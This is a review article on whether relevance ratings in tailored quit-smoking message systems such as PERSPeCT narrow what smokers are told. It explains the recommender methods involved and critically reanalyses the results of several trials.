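# Relevance feedback in personalised health messaging: does it narrow what people are told?

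## Relevance feedback and how to tell whether it narrows

Relevance feedback is a user's judgement of an item, such as a star rating, that a system uses to choose later items for that user or for similar users. The idea comes from document search. Film sites and news apps now rely on it, as do some health programmes that send people messages about smoking, exercise or diet. In health, it is part of tailoring, which means choosing or writing a message to fit one person's characteristics. Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Tailored Health Communication in a Digital World*, contrast tailoring with targeting, where everyone in a subgroup gets the same message. They report that tailored programmes change health behaviour, though the average effects are small, and that they do so partly through perceived relevance, because people process a message more deeply when they think it concerns them.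 A programme can therefore ask people how relevant each message felt and use their answers to choose later ones, but a person who keeps rating one kind of message highly may end up hearing about little else.

A smoker who wants to quit signs up for a programme that sends one message a day. On Monday the smoker gives five stars to a message with tips on avoiding weight gain. The programme keeps a profile of each user, a set of numbers for how strongly that person seems to favour each topic, and the rating raises the number for weight control. On Tuesday the programme compares its stock of messages (the message pool) with the updated profile and sends a good match, which is now more likely to concern weight. The smoker rates that message too, and the new rating influences what the programme sends next. This cycle is called a feedback loop. If a topic drops out of the messages, the smoker can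 no longer rate it, so the programme cannot detect whether the smoker later becomes interested in it again.

### Fixed rules and learning recommenders

Health programmes used computers to tailor messages for decades before they collected ratings. Designers decided in advance which characteristics mattered and wrote if-then rules for them. Sadasivam, Cutrona and colleagues (2016), in *Collective-Intelligence Recommender Systems*, illustrate the method with an invented smoker, John Smith, who has gained 10 to 20 pounds in each past attempt to quit. John registers with a web service that sends two emails a week for eight weeks. Because women tend to worry more about weight after quitting, the designers devote half of women's emails to weight and a quarter of men's. John gets a weight email in week two and likes it. The next five emails cover other topics, he doesn't get another weight email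 until week five, and he fails to quit.

In the other version of the story, a recommender system picks the emails. This is software that predicts which items a user will rate or respond to highly and shows those first. John looks at the site's page on weight, gets a weight email in week two and rates it highly. From then on he gets weight emails regularly, including a repeat of the one he liked, and he quits. The writers chose that ending, and they said that in 2016 no evidence existed on recommender systems in tailored health messaging. Their case against rules is stronger. Tailoring on gender alone takes two if-then statements, adding three age bands brings the total to six, and adding three stages of readiness to quit brings it to 18. A recommender estimates the match between person and message from the ratings, so an extra characteristic adds little work. But the version in which John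 quits also describes a narrowing of the range of messages he receives.

John gave the system two kinds of signal. His rating was explicit feedback, because the system asked for it. His visit to the weight page was implicit feedback, which a system infers from behaviour such as clicks and page views. Implicit signals take no effort from the user, but John may have opened that page out of worry or curiosity, or by accident. Explicit ratings are ambiguous too, because their meaning depends on the question. Sadasivam and colleagues suggest asking whether a message influences the person to change, whether it affected them emotionally, whether it was personally relevant, or whether they would like more like it. A frightening message about lung disease could score high on influence and low on wanting more, so the system would send more such messages or fewer depending on which question the designers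 had picked. Sadasivam and colleagues also warn that users may come to prefer messages that reinforce the habit the programme wants to reduce.

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's ratings from those of people who rated other items similarly. In its simplest form, the system finds the users whose ratings agree most closely with John's on the messages they have in common, then sends him messages that these "nearest neighbours" rated highly. It needs no labels on the messages, unlike a content-based recommender, which uses labels to match each message's topic or tone to the user's profile. A content-based system tends to concentrate on topics John has already praised. Collaborative filtering can send him a topic that is new to him because his neighbours liked it, but it can just as easily rank a topic low because they disliked it.

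### Rocchio's formula

Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, starts from a basic trouble of document search: a query may turn up a few relevant documents but almost never all of them. Most people also write poor queries, because they do not know what the collection contains. From the mid-1960s, researchers let searchers mark which of the first results were relevant and had the computer rewrite the query accordingly. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, describe this as moving the query towards the relevant items and away from the others. The best-known recipe is Rocchio's, which Salton's SMART search system popularised around 1970. With a user's profile in place of the query, it reads:

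new profile = a × old profile + b × average of items judged relevant − c × average of items judged not relevant

The weights a, b and c set how much the old profile counts relative to the new judgements. The textbook page *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* gives 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values. Likes count for more than dislikes because positive feedback has proved much more useful in search, and many systems ignore dislikes by setting c to zero.

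Suppose the smoker's profile has two entries, weight control and medicines, and starts at (0.5, 0.5). A message purely about weight control is (1, 0) and one purely about medicines is (0, 1). The smoker marks two weight-control messages relevant and one medicines message irrelevant. The weight entry becomes 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, and the medicines entry becomes 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. After three ratings, the profile has gone from an even split to about 78% weight control and 22% medicines.

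The smoker's next messages depend on how the programme selects them, which the formula does not specify. If the programme draws topics in proportion to the profile, roughly one message in five will still concern medicines. If it always sends the best match, it will never send another message about medicines, because a message about weight scores 1.25 and one about medicines scores 0.35.

The effect of repeated ratings depends on where each update starts. If the smoker keeps giving the same pattern of ratings and each update starts from the latest profile, the profile moves to (2.0, 0.2), then to (2.75, 0.05). In the fourth round the medicines entry would go negative, so Rocchio's method sets it to zero. If each update instead starts from the original (0.5, 0.5) and averages all the ratings so far, the profile stays at 78 to 22 however long the smoker goes on. Salton and Buckley recommend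 keeping the original query terms in the new query because that improves search results. In a health programme, the same practice would limit the narrowing.

Feedback does not always narrow a search, because a document that a searcher marks as relevant usually contains terms missing from the query, and the formula adds them. A weight-control message that also discusses stress would add stress to the smoker's profile for the first time.

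The usual remedy for a loop that has stopped learning is exploration, which means showing some items that the system does not predict will rate best, to keep learning about them. If the smoker's daily programme chose one message in ten at random from the two topics, the smoker would receive a medicines message about every three weeks and could rate it differently. Some systems do something similar simply for variety. The simulated recommender in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) occasionally shows users content that it has not fitted to them, much as TikTok checks that consecutive videos differ.

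### Narrowing and belief reinforcement

Narrowing is a fall in the range of topics, techniques or viewpoints a person receives, compared with what they would have received without the feedback. Belief reinforcement happens when what a person sees strengthens their existing view. The two need separate evidence. Suppose the smoker marked the medicines message down because they believed nicotine patches are as bad as cigarettes. The feedback loop then removes medicines from the messages, which is narrowing. The smoker's opinion of patches may harden, stay the same, or soften after a chat with a pharmacist. Researchers can't tell which from the programme's message logs, so they have to ask the smoker before and after.

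Two popular terms, "echo chamber" and "filter bubble", blur this line. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the first in 2001, and the writer Eli Pariser coined the second a decade later. Pariser used his term for both a loss of chance discoveries and a kind of self-indoctrination, and researchers have since used it in both senses. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, examined how 40 empirical studies had measured it. Some looked at what the system recommended, some at what users then clicked or consumed, and others at whether users' preferences had grown stronger. The paper's most useful distinction is that recommenders are the main cause of filter bubbles, while people create echo chambers largely through their own choices of content and company. Here, "filter bubble" means narrowing caused by automated selection, and "echo chamber"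 means a setting in which repeated exposure to agreeing material strengthens views or interests.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, would drop these terms and instead study what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Each affects the next, and the software directly controls only the step from engagement to what it shows. They say a limited diet of information is of interest only if it changes what people think. That condition is fair for political news but too strict for health, because a smoker who never hears about a treatment has lost an option even if their beliefs haven't changed.

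There is more evidence for the early part of the cycle. Sadiq and Shukla (2026), in *Consensus or conflict?*, reviewed 60 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found more extensive and direct evidence that recommenders change what people see than that they polarise attitudes, though only a subset of the studies observed feedback directly. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, called the evidence for filter bubbles and echo chambers scant, since users of search engines and social media seem, if anything, to have a more varied news diet than non-users. Much of this literature concerns news and politics, so it is a weak guide to a programme with a few hundred messages about one habit.

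### Measuring range

Counting topics is too crude a measure of range, because a programme that sends 97 messages on weight and one each on three other topics still covers four. Entropy also accounts for the share of messages on each topic. If p is a topic's share, entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all topics, measured in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the topic of a randomly chosen message. Four equally frequent topics require two questions, so their entropy is 2 bits. A mix of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent has an entropy of about 1.36 bits, because asking whether the message is on the main topic is usually enough to identify it.

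Entropies in bits are awkward to compare, as Jost (2006) showed for species counts in *Entropy and diversity*. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight, yet their entropies are 4 bits and 3. Jost converts entropy into the number of equally common types that would produce it, by raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. For messages, this gives the effective number of topics. Four equal topics give 4, the 70/10/10/10 mix gives 2.6, and the smoker's 78 to 22 split gives about 1.7, compared with 2 for the even split.

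The figure depends on how messages are labelled and how many there are. Thirty messages on weight control count as one topic, but they may use many different behaviour change techniques, which are defined ways of motivating change such as self-monitoring or stressing the benefits of acting. John's 16 emails, drawn at random from four equal topics, would seldom split evenly, so even random selection would usually score a little under 4. The figure also has to be calculated for each person before averaging across people. If four smokers each hear about only one topic, different for each, the pooled messages score 4 even though each smoker scores 1. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes the variety within one person's consumption from the variety between people, and finds that recommendations can affect both.

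### What the person would have received otherwise

A fall over time in the range of what people choose does not by itself show that recommendations caused it. Nguyen (2014) followed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, through successive blocks of ten ratings, and compared people who took its recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who never did. The films people watched grew more alike over time, but less so for those who followed recommendations. Users chose whether to follow them, so some other difference between the groups might explain the gap. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) offers a possible mechanism. In its simulation, people judged unfamiliar items by their similarity to familiar ones, and each person's choices grew more alike even without a recommender. Recommendations weakened that drift in each simulated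 person but made different people's choices more alike. In contrast, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz and colleagues, reports a field experiment on the audio service Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations increased listening and made each person's listening more uniform.

Every case therefore needs a comparison with what the same person would have received without the feedback. *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) builds part of this into its definition of a filter bubble as "a decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time" that results from the choices of those who shape the recommendations. The condition about causes is the more important part, and a before-and-after chart cannot show that it is met.

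A person can't receive two message streams at once, so the cleanest design assigns people at random, collects ratings from everyone, and uses the ratings in one group only. The rest of the tailoring has to stay the same in both groups, because other data could also narrow the messages. Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity*, list age, medical history, time and location among the data that health recommenders use, alongside what a user has searched for, liked or rated. If the alternative to using feedback is a known rule or a random draw, researchers can compare the range of messages without a second group by running that alternative on a computer for each participant and scoring the messages it would have sent. Measuring belief reinforcement still requires real people who received the other messages.

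Whether relevance feedback appears to narrow what people are told can depend on what it is compared with. A 70/10/10/10 mix of four topics has about 2.6 effective topics, which is 1.4 fewer than an even mix. But it is more varied than a fixed rule that sends 85 per cent of its messages on one topic and 5 per cent on each of the others, which has about 1.8 effective topics.

### When a narrower mix does harm

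Tailoring is meant to drop irrelevant messages. A smoker who isn't afraid of gaining weight loses nothing when the messages about weight stop, and may read the remaining ones more carefully. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) contrasts someone looking up a football score, who wants a short list, with someone looking for a child's present without a specific idea, who needs a broad one. A person in a quit programme can need a narrow set of messages one week and a broad set another.

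Narrowing does harm when it removes a message the person needs. People may rate a message about medicines low because it is dull, because it is alarming, or because they have already decided against the treatment, but a star rating records only the dislike. Rocchio's update can then reduce the topic's weight to zero, and a smoker whose cravings later become unbearable will get no messages about medicines. The effective number of topics doesn't detect this, because a programme that drops medicines may score the same as one that drops celebrity quitting stories. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which messages must be sent. Sadasivam and colleagues suggest hybrid systems, in which designers fix the top-level division of users and the algorithm refines the choice of messages within each group. In the same way, a programme could send a short protected list to everyone, whatever their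 ratings, and let the algorithm choose the rest.

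## A quit-smoking email service that learned from daily ratings

The Massachusetts researchers who invented John Smith had by then built a hybrid system of this kind, called PERSPeCT (Patient Experience Recommender System for Persuasive Communication Tailoring), and tried it on real smokers. *Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues, 2016) describes its first randomised trial, which ran from October 2014 to January 2015. Each smoker received one email a day and rated it, and the system used the ratings to pick later emails. One rule written by the designers restricted the choice, and an algorithm chose among the emails the rule allowed.

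The pool held 261 messages from an earlier trial of 900 smokers. Doctors, nurses and behaviour specialists wrote most of them, and current and former smokers wrote about a fifth. About 53% described behavioural methods, such as distraction or finding a substitute for a cigarette, and 40% offered motivation, such as reasons to quit. Kamberi, Weitz and colleagues (2025) used the same pool in a later version of the system, described in *Testing a Machine Learning–Based Adaptive Motivational System for Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Smokers (Adapt2Quit)*. They add that 27% dealt with health, including the risks of smoking, and 20% with social life and support. The categories overlap. Even a random draw from this pool would therefore have leaned towards practical tips.

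### One question out of four

To choose the rating question, the researchers had 100 current or former smokers rate five random messages each on influence, emotional response, relevance and preference. The four answers gave similar information, so the researchers kept one question to save users effort. Smokers would say how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "This message influences me to QUIT smoking." The researchers chose this question because it had predicted outcomes well in an earlier trial.

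The evidence for dropping the other three scales is weak. In the pilot, a hundred people rated five messages each, giving 500 sets of answers, or fewer than two per message if the pilot drew on the whole pool. That is enough to show that the four scales rise and fall together, but too little to identify the few messages on which they differ. Those messages matter for narrowing, and the frightening one about lung disease from the earlier example could be among them.

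A second group of 846 current or former smokers then rated 20 messages each on influence alone. Their 16,920 ratings, about 65 per message, gave the algorithm data to use before the first user signed up.

### Filling in the blanks

The ratings can be laid out as a table with a row for each smoker and a column for each message. Each smoker rated only 20 of the 261 messages, so 92% of the cells are empty. Matrix factorisation fills them with predictions. It gives each smoker and each message a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the smoker's first number by the message's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and so on, then adds the results. It adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the actual ratings, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

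Here is an invented example with two numbers each, shown in brackets:

| | Weight control (2, 0) | Stress (1, 1) | Nicotine patches (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ana's score for the stress message is (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for, but in this example the first happens to track interest in weight and the second interest in medicines.

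A new smoker, Carla, gives the weight-control message a 4. Only her first number affects that score, so it must be 2, but her second number could still be almost anything. Ordinary factorisation would choose one value for it, while the Bayesian kind, which PERSPeCT used, makes a prediction from each of a range of plausible values and averages them. If every value from 1 to 2 is equally plausible, Carla's predicted score is 3.5 for stress and 3 for patches, so the system sends the stress message. Carla gives it a 3. That puts her second number at 1, so her predicted score for patches drops from 3 to 2, even though she has never seen a message about them. Ana, who gave the other two messages the same ratings as Carla, gave patches a 2.

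The team chose this method after testing it against four other algorithms, hiding four of each test smoker's ratings and predicting them from five, ten or sixteen others. Its predictions were slightly better. Adding topic labels and records of website visits did not improve them, so the designers left that data out. The algorithm therefore had no information about message topics and could not detect that it had stopped sending messages about medicines. The trial reports do not describe any exploration either.

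The designers' only rule was that the algorithm had to choose from messages coded for the smoker's stage of readiness to quit. Smokers reported their stage when they signed up, from not thinking of quitting to having already quit. The rule shrinks the pool of messages before anyone has rated one, but this is ordinary tailoring, unrelated to feedback.

### The first trial

The researchers recruited 120 smokers through their university hospital and its clinics and randomly assigned 74 to PERSPeCT and 46 to an older system. The older system used the same 261 messages and also matched them to readiness. Within a readiness group it picked at random, according to Faro, Orvek and colleagues (2019), in *Dissemination and Effectiveness of the Peer Marketing and Messaging*, the protocol for a later trial. Everyone rated their emails, but only PERSPeCT used the ratings. A later trial in Taiwan has the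 same design. PERSPeCT also used the 846 earlier smokers' ratings, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of each smoker's own feedback.

Participants could earn up to $100 in gift cards, partly for rating, and 93 of the 120 rated all 30 messages. The researchers averaged each group's ratings day by day and counted the days on which the average reached 4, which meant "agree". PERSPeCT's average reached 4 on 73% of days and the older system's on 44% (P = .02, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty). These percentages don't match the counts Sadasivam and colleagues published, 23 and 14 days out of 30, which come to 77% and 47%. Later papers from the same team give 74% and 45%, which would fit 23 and 14 days out of 31. On any of these figures, PERSPeCT was ahead by about nine days.

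Counting days above a threshold makes a modest gap look large when both groups' ratings are close to it. Over the first 12 days, PERSPeCT's emails averaged 4.10 and the older system's 3.86. Later the averages were 4.05 and 3.98, a gap that could easily be due to chance (P = .12). PERSPeCT's lead shrank as it collected more ratings from each smoker, but the lead should have grown if the system had been learning their tastes. Most of the advantage probably came from the 846 earlier raters, whose scores let PERSPeCT start with messages that were already popular. The trial can't confirm this, because no group received messages chosen from the earlier ratings alone.

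Among smokers who answered at 30 days, 36% of the PERSPeCT group (20 of 55) and 32% of the other group (11 of 34) had stopped smoking for at least one day because they were trying to quit. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .70), so the trial gives no reason to think that PERSPeCT helped anyone quit. Yet Faro, Nagawa and colleagues wrote in *Comparison of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (2020) that PERSPeCT had outperformed the older system on 30-day cessation as well as on ratings, and Kamberi and colleagues made much the same claim in 2025.

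The 2020 paper's data don't support the claim. It compares 55 African American smokers with 64 white smokers from the first trial, and finds that 59% of the African American smokers and 38% of the white smokers stopped smoking for a day. Everyone in both groups used PERSPeCT, so the comparison doesn't test whether the algorithm works better than a simple rule. The researchers also recruited the two groups in different ways, more than two years apart.

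### The larger trial

In *Effect of a Machine Learning Recommender System and Viral Peer Marketing Intervention*, Faro, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,487 smokers across the United States between 2017 and 2019 and assigned about half to the recommender and half to the readiness rule. Six months later, they asked participants whether they had smoked even one puff in the past week. Among those who answered, 35.4% of the recommender group had quit (146 of 412), compared with 40.1% of the rule group (156 of 389). After adjustment for sex and education, the odds of quitting with the recommender were 0.81 times the odds with the rule (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.08), so the data fit anything from a substantial disadvantage to a slight advantage for the recommender.

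Almost half the participants did not answer the final survey. Counting them all as still smoking gives quit rates of 19.7% and 20.9%, which does not change the conclusion. Faro and colleagues suggest that the older system was hard to beat because it had raised quit rates in an earlier trial, and that ratings from about 900 people, far fewer than companies such as Amazon have, were too few to train a recommender well.

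The recommender also had few new ratings to learn from. Chen, Houston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the use of a recommender system for selecting optimal messages*, followed 731 of its users. Nobody paid them to rate the emails, and 279 (38%) never did. The average user rated 24% of the emails. Those who did rate gave high scores that varied little, and 37% rated every message as influential. Chen and colleagues concede that the system can't learn much from such scores and propose a wider scale, such as 1 to 10.

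After a low rating, the next message scored higher at least 80% of the time for 58% of the users the researchers could test. But most ratings were high, so almost any message sent after a low one would probably have scored better. Without a comparison group, this result does not show that the system was learning.

### What a rating measures

A loop like this works only if the messages people call influential actually influence them. Researchers who test adverts and health campaigns call such judgements perceived message effectiveness and have long used them to choose between drafts. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and people's attitudes (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect relation). Seth Noar and colleagues later pooled six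 studies that followed people who had seen anti-tobacco messages, and found that participants' ratings of the messages correlated .26 with intending to quit and .20 with behaviour such as quitting.

These correlations show that people who rate a message highly are more likely to change, which may only mean that keen people give high marks. They don't show which of two messages will work better. Suppose three smokers read message A, rate it 3, 4 and 5, and then cut down by 1, 3 and 5 cigarettes a day. Three others read message B, rate it 2, 3 and 4, and cut down by 2, 4 and 6. Higher ratings go with bigger cuts in both groups and in all six smokers taken together. Yet message A has the higher average rating, 4 against 3, while message B produces the larger average cut, 4 cigarettes a day against 3.

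In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. The message people rated higher was also the more effective one in 58% of them, which was not significantly better than chance. PERSPeCT makes a more specific assumption, that the messages a smoker rates highly help that same smoker more than the ones he or she rates low. Neither O'Keefe's review nor PERSPeCT's trials tested this.

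The PERSPeCT data have the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues found that 32.5% of users whose average rating was above 4.5 had quit at six months, against 10.9% of those who averaged 3 or less. Similarly, 27% of users who rated over 60% of their emails quit, against 12.5% of those who rated none. But the study was observational, and smokers who are determined to quit will probably open more emails, rate more of them and quit more often whatever the emails contain.

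The way the study counted quitters also distorts its results. It treated everyone who missed the final survey as still smoking, and 71% of the people who never rated missed it, against 5% of the frequent raters. These figures imply that about 82 non-raters answered the survey, of whom 35 (43%) had quit, and about 141 frequent raters answered, of whom 40 (28%) had quit. Among people who answered, then, non-raters were more likely to have quit, which reverses the order. That result isn't trustworthy either, since non-raters who had quit may have been more willing to answer, but it shows that the link between rating and quitting depends heavily on what researchers assume about people who missed the survey.

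Smokers who give a message the same rating can also react to it in opposite ways. In their earlier paper, Sadasivam and colleagues give the example of a tip to listen to music, which relaxes some smokers and makes others want a cigarette. The system cannot tell from a smoker's liking the tip which effect it had.

### Messages people would rather not receive

People tend to be more critical of a health message when it threatens them personally, which psychologists call defensive processing. In a 1992 experiment by Liberman and Chaiken, coffee drinkers were more critical than non-drinkers of the threatening parts of a report linking caffeine to disease. Something similar may happen with tobacco warnings. In *Perceived efficacy of existing waterpipe tobacco warning labels*, non-smokers rated the warnings as more effective than waterpipe smokers did, and "smoking causes lung cancer" got the lowest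 score. The researchers attribute the low score to smokers' false sense of safety, though that warning may also score badly because people have read it so often.

Other studies point the other way. In *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes*, 2,249 participants rated a message about formaldehyde most effective, and it also stirred the most negative emotion. But most of them had never used e-cigarettes, so the message threatened few of them. Young adults in *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* gave their highest ratings to messages about heart disease, lung problems and cancer-causing chemicals. The evidence most applicable to PERSPeCT comes from smokers. *A Web-Based Intervention to Increase Smokers’ Intentions to Participate* showed them videos about either the risks of continuing to smoke or the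 benefits of quitting, and they rated the two about equally relevant (3.66 and 3.70 on average, P = .78).

Frightening messages therefore don't always get poor ratings, and a feedback loop would not necessarily remove them for everyone. The risk of losing them is greater for a person with a reason to be afraid. For example, a smoker with a persistent cough might resent a message about the early signs of lung disease and give it a 2. Matrix factorisation would then lower the smoker's predicted scores for that message and for others with a similar pattern of past ratings, which could include advice to see a doctor. Those messages would rank lower and might stop reaching the smoker.

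The loop could drop disease messages even for a smoker who has never rated one. If enough of the 846 earlier raters gave these messages low ratings, the system would start by predicting low ratings for all of them from a new smoker, who might then receive 30 emails without seeing any.

The same smoker might instead ignore the email. People often avoid health information they expect to be unwelcome, and an unopened email gets no rating, so the effect depends on how the designers handle missing ratings.

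### How varied the emails were

No PERSPeCT paper reports the range of messages each person received, though the researchers had most of what they needed to calculate it. Faro and colleagues' 2019 protocol describes 48 content codes in eight categories, including behavioural treatments, medicines, motivations and health. Those codes and a record of who received which messages could be used to calculate the effective number of topics for each smoker. The results could then be compared with those for the group on the older system, which picked messages at random within each readiness stage. The trials also didn't measure whether smokers' existing beliefs, such as those about nicotine patches, had grown stronger, so PERSPeCT offers no evidence on belief reinforcement.

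There are a few indirect clues. At the end of the first trial, 64% of PERSPeCT smokers said the messages had influenced them to use nicotine replacement, against 46% of the others. For getting support from people around them, the figures were 64% and 76%. A different mix of messages could explain both gaps, but so could chance (P = .09 and P = .22). Chen and colleagues list the ten messages with the highest average ratings in the larger trial. Six were about treatment methods, chiefly behavioural ones, and four were about the benefits of quitting, though some also fitted a third group on motivation. None was mainly about medicines or the dangers of smoking. Kamberi and colleagues found that only 3 of the 20 messages rated highest by people who hadn't finished high school were also in the college graduates' top 20, so a system that follows ratings could send the two groups very different advice.

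The clearest sign of narrowing comes from how the larger trial's system handled unrated messages. Chen and colleagues report that when a smoker did not rate a message, the system sent the same one again. The average user received 59 emails and rated 13. Since each rating released at most one new message, the average user can have seen only about 14 different messages. The 279 people who never rated would have received a single message repeatedly for six months. Faro and colleagues' 2023 paper describes a lighter schedule, which works out at about 30 emails, but the rule would have the same effect.

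If the system followed that rule throughout, missing ratings narrowed what people received far more than low ratings could have. Faro and colleagues do not mention the rule when they discuss why the recommender failed to beat the older system, but it could be part of the reason. To fix this, Chen and colleagues suggest either sending another message at random or treating more than a week of silence as a negative rating. Random messages would widen the range, but treating silence as a negative rating could make the system stop sending messages on a topic because the smoker is avoiding it.

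Adapt2Quit, the version that Kamberi and colleagues describe, no longer repeats messages. It texts low-income smokers daily for a month and then every two weeks until six months. When a smoker doesn't reply, the system relies on five ratings given at enrolment and on earlier participants' ratings. Someone who never rates again would still see about 40 different messages. The trial enrolled 757 people and finished its follow-up in November 2024. Its control group received no motivational messages, so the results can show whether the texts help people quit but not what the ratings contribute.

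## A trial that used relevance ratings in one group and ignored them in the other

Like PERSPeCT's first trial, a later one in Taiwan collected message ratings from both groups but used them in only one. Hors-Fraile, Candel and colleagues ran it from November 2017 to January 2020 (*Applying Collective Intelligence in Health Recommender Systems for Smoking Cessation*, 2022). Their phone app sent smokers motivational messages and let them rate each one from one to five stars, with a single rating for both relevance and usefulness. The software randomly assigned each new user to one of two versions that looked the same. For 181 smokers (the random-draw group), it drew messages at random from those that fitted the person's profile. For the other 190 (the ratings group), it favoured messages that similar users had rated highly.

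All 371 smokers had set a quit date and had not cancelled it within a day. Another 473 people registered but did not reach that point. Nobody recruited the smokers, paid them or pressed them for answers, so the trial shows how people use such an app when left alone.

### How the app chose a message

The pool held 311 messages. A behavioural scientist wrote them in English, and two Taiwanese doctors checked the Mandarin translations. The messages covered reasons for quitting, support from other people, ways of resisting temptation, confidence, and plans such as throwing away every ashtray in the house. None gave advice on medicines, so no smoker in either group could learn about nicotine patches from the app, regardless of ratings.

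In both groups, the app first removed unsuitable messages. Each message had labels describing its intended readers, such as their sex, age group, daily cigarettes, weekly spending on tobacco and days since quitting. A single mismatch blocked the message, so one written for women in their first week after quitting could not reach a man on his ninth day. The researchers wanted a poor choice by the algorithm to produce a dull message at worst, not one that was wrong for the reader.

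The app then counted how often it had sent each remaining message to that person and kept only those it had sent least. A smoker could not get a message twice until the app had sent every other message that currently suited them. The app never sent anyone the same message more than three times, and the second and third copies included a sentence saying it was a repeat. The app could not have followed PERSPeCT's rule of resending an unrated email.

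The two groups differed only in the last step. In the random-draw group, every remaining message had the same chance of being chosen. In the ratings group, the app ran a lottery weighted by score, so a message with a score of 0.9 was three times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.3. A message that nobody had rated got 0.5. The lottery and the 0.5 default both act as a crude form of exploration, because every message keeps some chance of being chosen unless its score is zero.

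To calculate the scores, the app first measured how similar users were by how many answers they had in common on nine compulsory profile questions and up to 51 voluntary ones. It then multiplied each user's rating of a message by that user's similarity to the recipient, added up the results and rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

Adding up ratings instead of averaging them can give a message a higher score just because more people rated it. Suppose three smokers whose profiles match the recipient's exactly each give message A two stars, and one such smoker gives message B five. Message A scores 6 and message B scores 5, although all three smokers rated A poorly. The researchers describe no correction for the number of ratings. If the software followed the published formula, it partly favoured messages that many people had rated over those that people had rated well.

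The calculation also left out the recipient's own ratings. A smoker who gave one star to every message about social pressure would keep receiving them at the same rate, unless similar smokers disliked them too. Ratings from the random-draw group affected only the messages that the ratings group received.

### What the two groups did

Hors-Fraile and colleagues divided the six months into seven intervals, starting with single weeks and ending with two-month blocks. They tested whether the groups differed overall and whether the gap between them changed over time:

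| Measure | Random-draw group | Ratings group | P, difference between groups | P, change in the gap over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average star rating | 3.84 | 4.19 | .35 | .90 |
| Messages rated | 3.59 | 3.31 | .88 | .92 |
| Days on which the person opened the app | 2.74 | 1.99 | .04 | .05 |
| Abstinence reports sent | 1.11 | 0.70 | .001 | .34 |
| Quit attempts | 1.43 | 1.71 | .28 | not tested |
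| Not smoking, averaged over intervals | 48.8% | 37.9% | .12 | .74 |
| Not smoking at last report | 54% | 30.2% | .02 | not applicable |
| Not smoking at last report, counting people who never reported as smokers | 11% | 8.4% | .39 | not applicable |

The averages for ratings, active days and reports seem to be per person per interval, because they roughly match the trial's totals of 843 ratings and 373 reports only if read that way. Either way, the typical participant opened the app on only a few days in six months.

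The ratings group gave its messages slightly more stars, but the evidence is very weak. The 843 ratings came from 57 people, 30 of them in the ratings group. The odds of a higher rating in that group were 2.3 times those in the random-draw group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 12.9. The system also had few ratings to learn from, with fewer than three per message by the end of the trial and almost none when the early users joined. With no ratings, every message scores 0.5 and the weighted lottery is the same as a random draw, so the first smokers in both groups received much the same treatment.

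### Who sent in reports

Among people who reported whether they were smoking, 54% of the random-draw group had stopped at their last report, against 30% of the ratings group. These percentages correspond to 20 of 37 people and 16 of 53. About four-fifths of the random-draw group and nearly three-quarters of the ratings group never reported whether they were smoking. As a share of everyone in each group, 11% of the random-draw group and 8.4% of the ratings group had stopped. The paper's discussion swaps these last two figures, but the odds ratio in its results fits only the order given here.

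The groups had similar numbers of quitters, 20 in the random-draw group and 16 in the ratings group. They differed much more in how many people reported smoking, with 17 in the random-draw group and 37 in the ratings group. If 16 more people in the random-draw group had reported and all of them had relapsed, the quit rates would have been 38% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce. The analysis also treats each person's last report as their status for the whole six months, even if that report dates from the first fortnight.

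Hors-Fraile and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how soon people stopped rating, reporting or opening the app, but the groups could still have differed in who stayed. The random-draw group sent more reports from fewer people, as it would if a small core of successful quitters kept checking in. The spread of active days was also nearly twice as wide in that group (a standard deviation of 4.4, against 2.3), which suggests a few very frequent users. Sending a report requires opening the app. The differences in reports, active days and quitting may therefore all come from the same handful of people.

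### The subgroups

The researchers also looked for differences by gender, age, nicotine dependence, motivation and whether people had completed the voluntary questions. With five or more outcomes, that makes at least 25 extra tests, and about one should have a p-value below .05 by chance. Some tests were unlikely to detect a difference, such as the one for age, which had only 27 participants in the older group.

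In the ratings group, smokers who answered the voluntary questions gave the algorithm more to match on, so they should have received better messages. They rated their messages no higher than other people did, but they made 1.87 times as many quit attempts as those who left the questions blank. In the random-draw group, the ratio was 1.34 (P = .042 for the difference between the two effects). A higher count can mean more relapses as well as more determination, because a smoker who succeeds the first time makes only one attempt.

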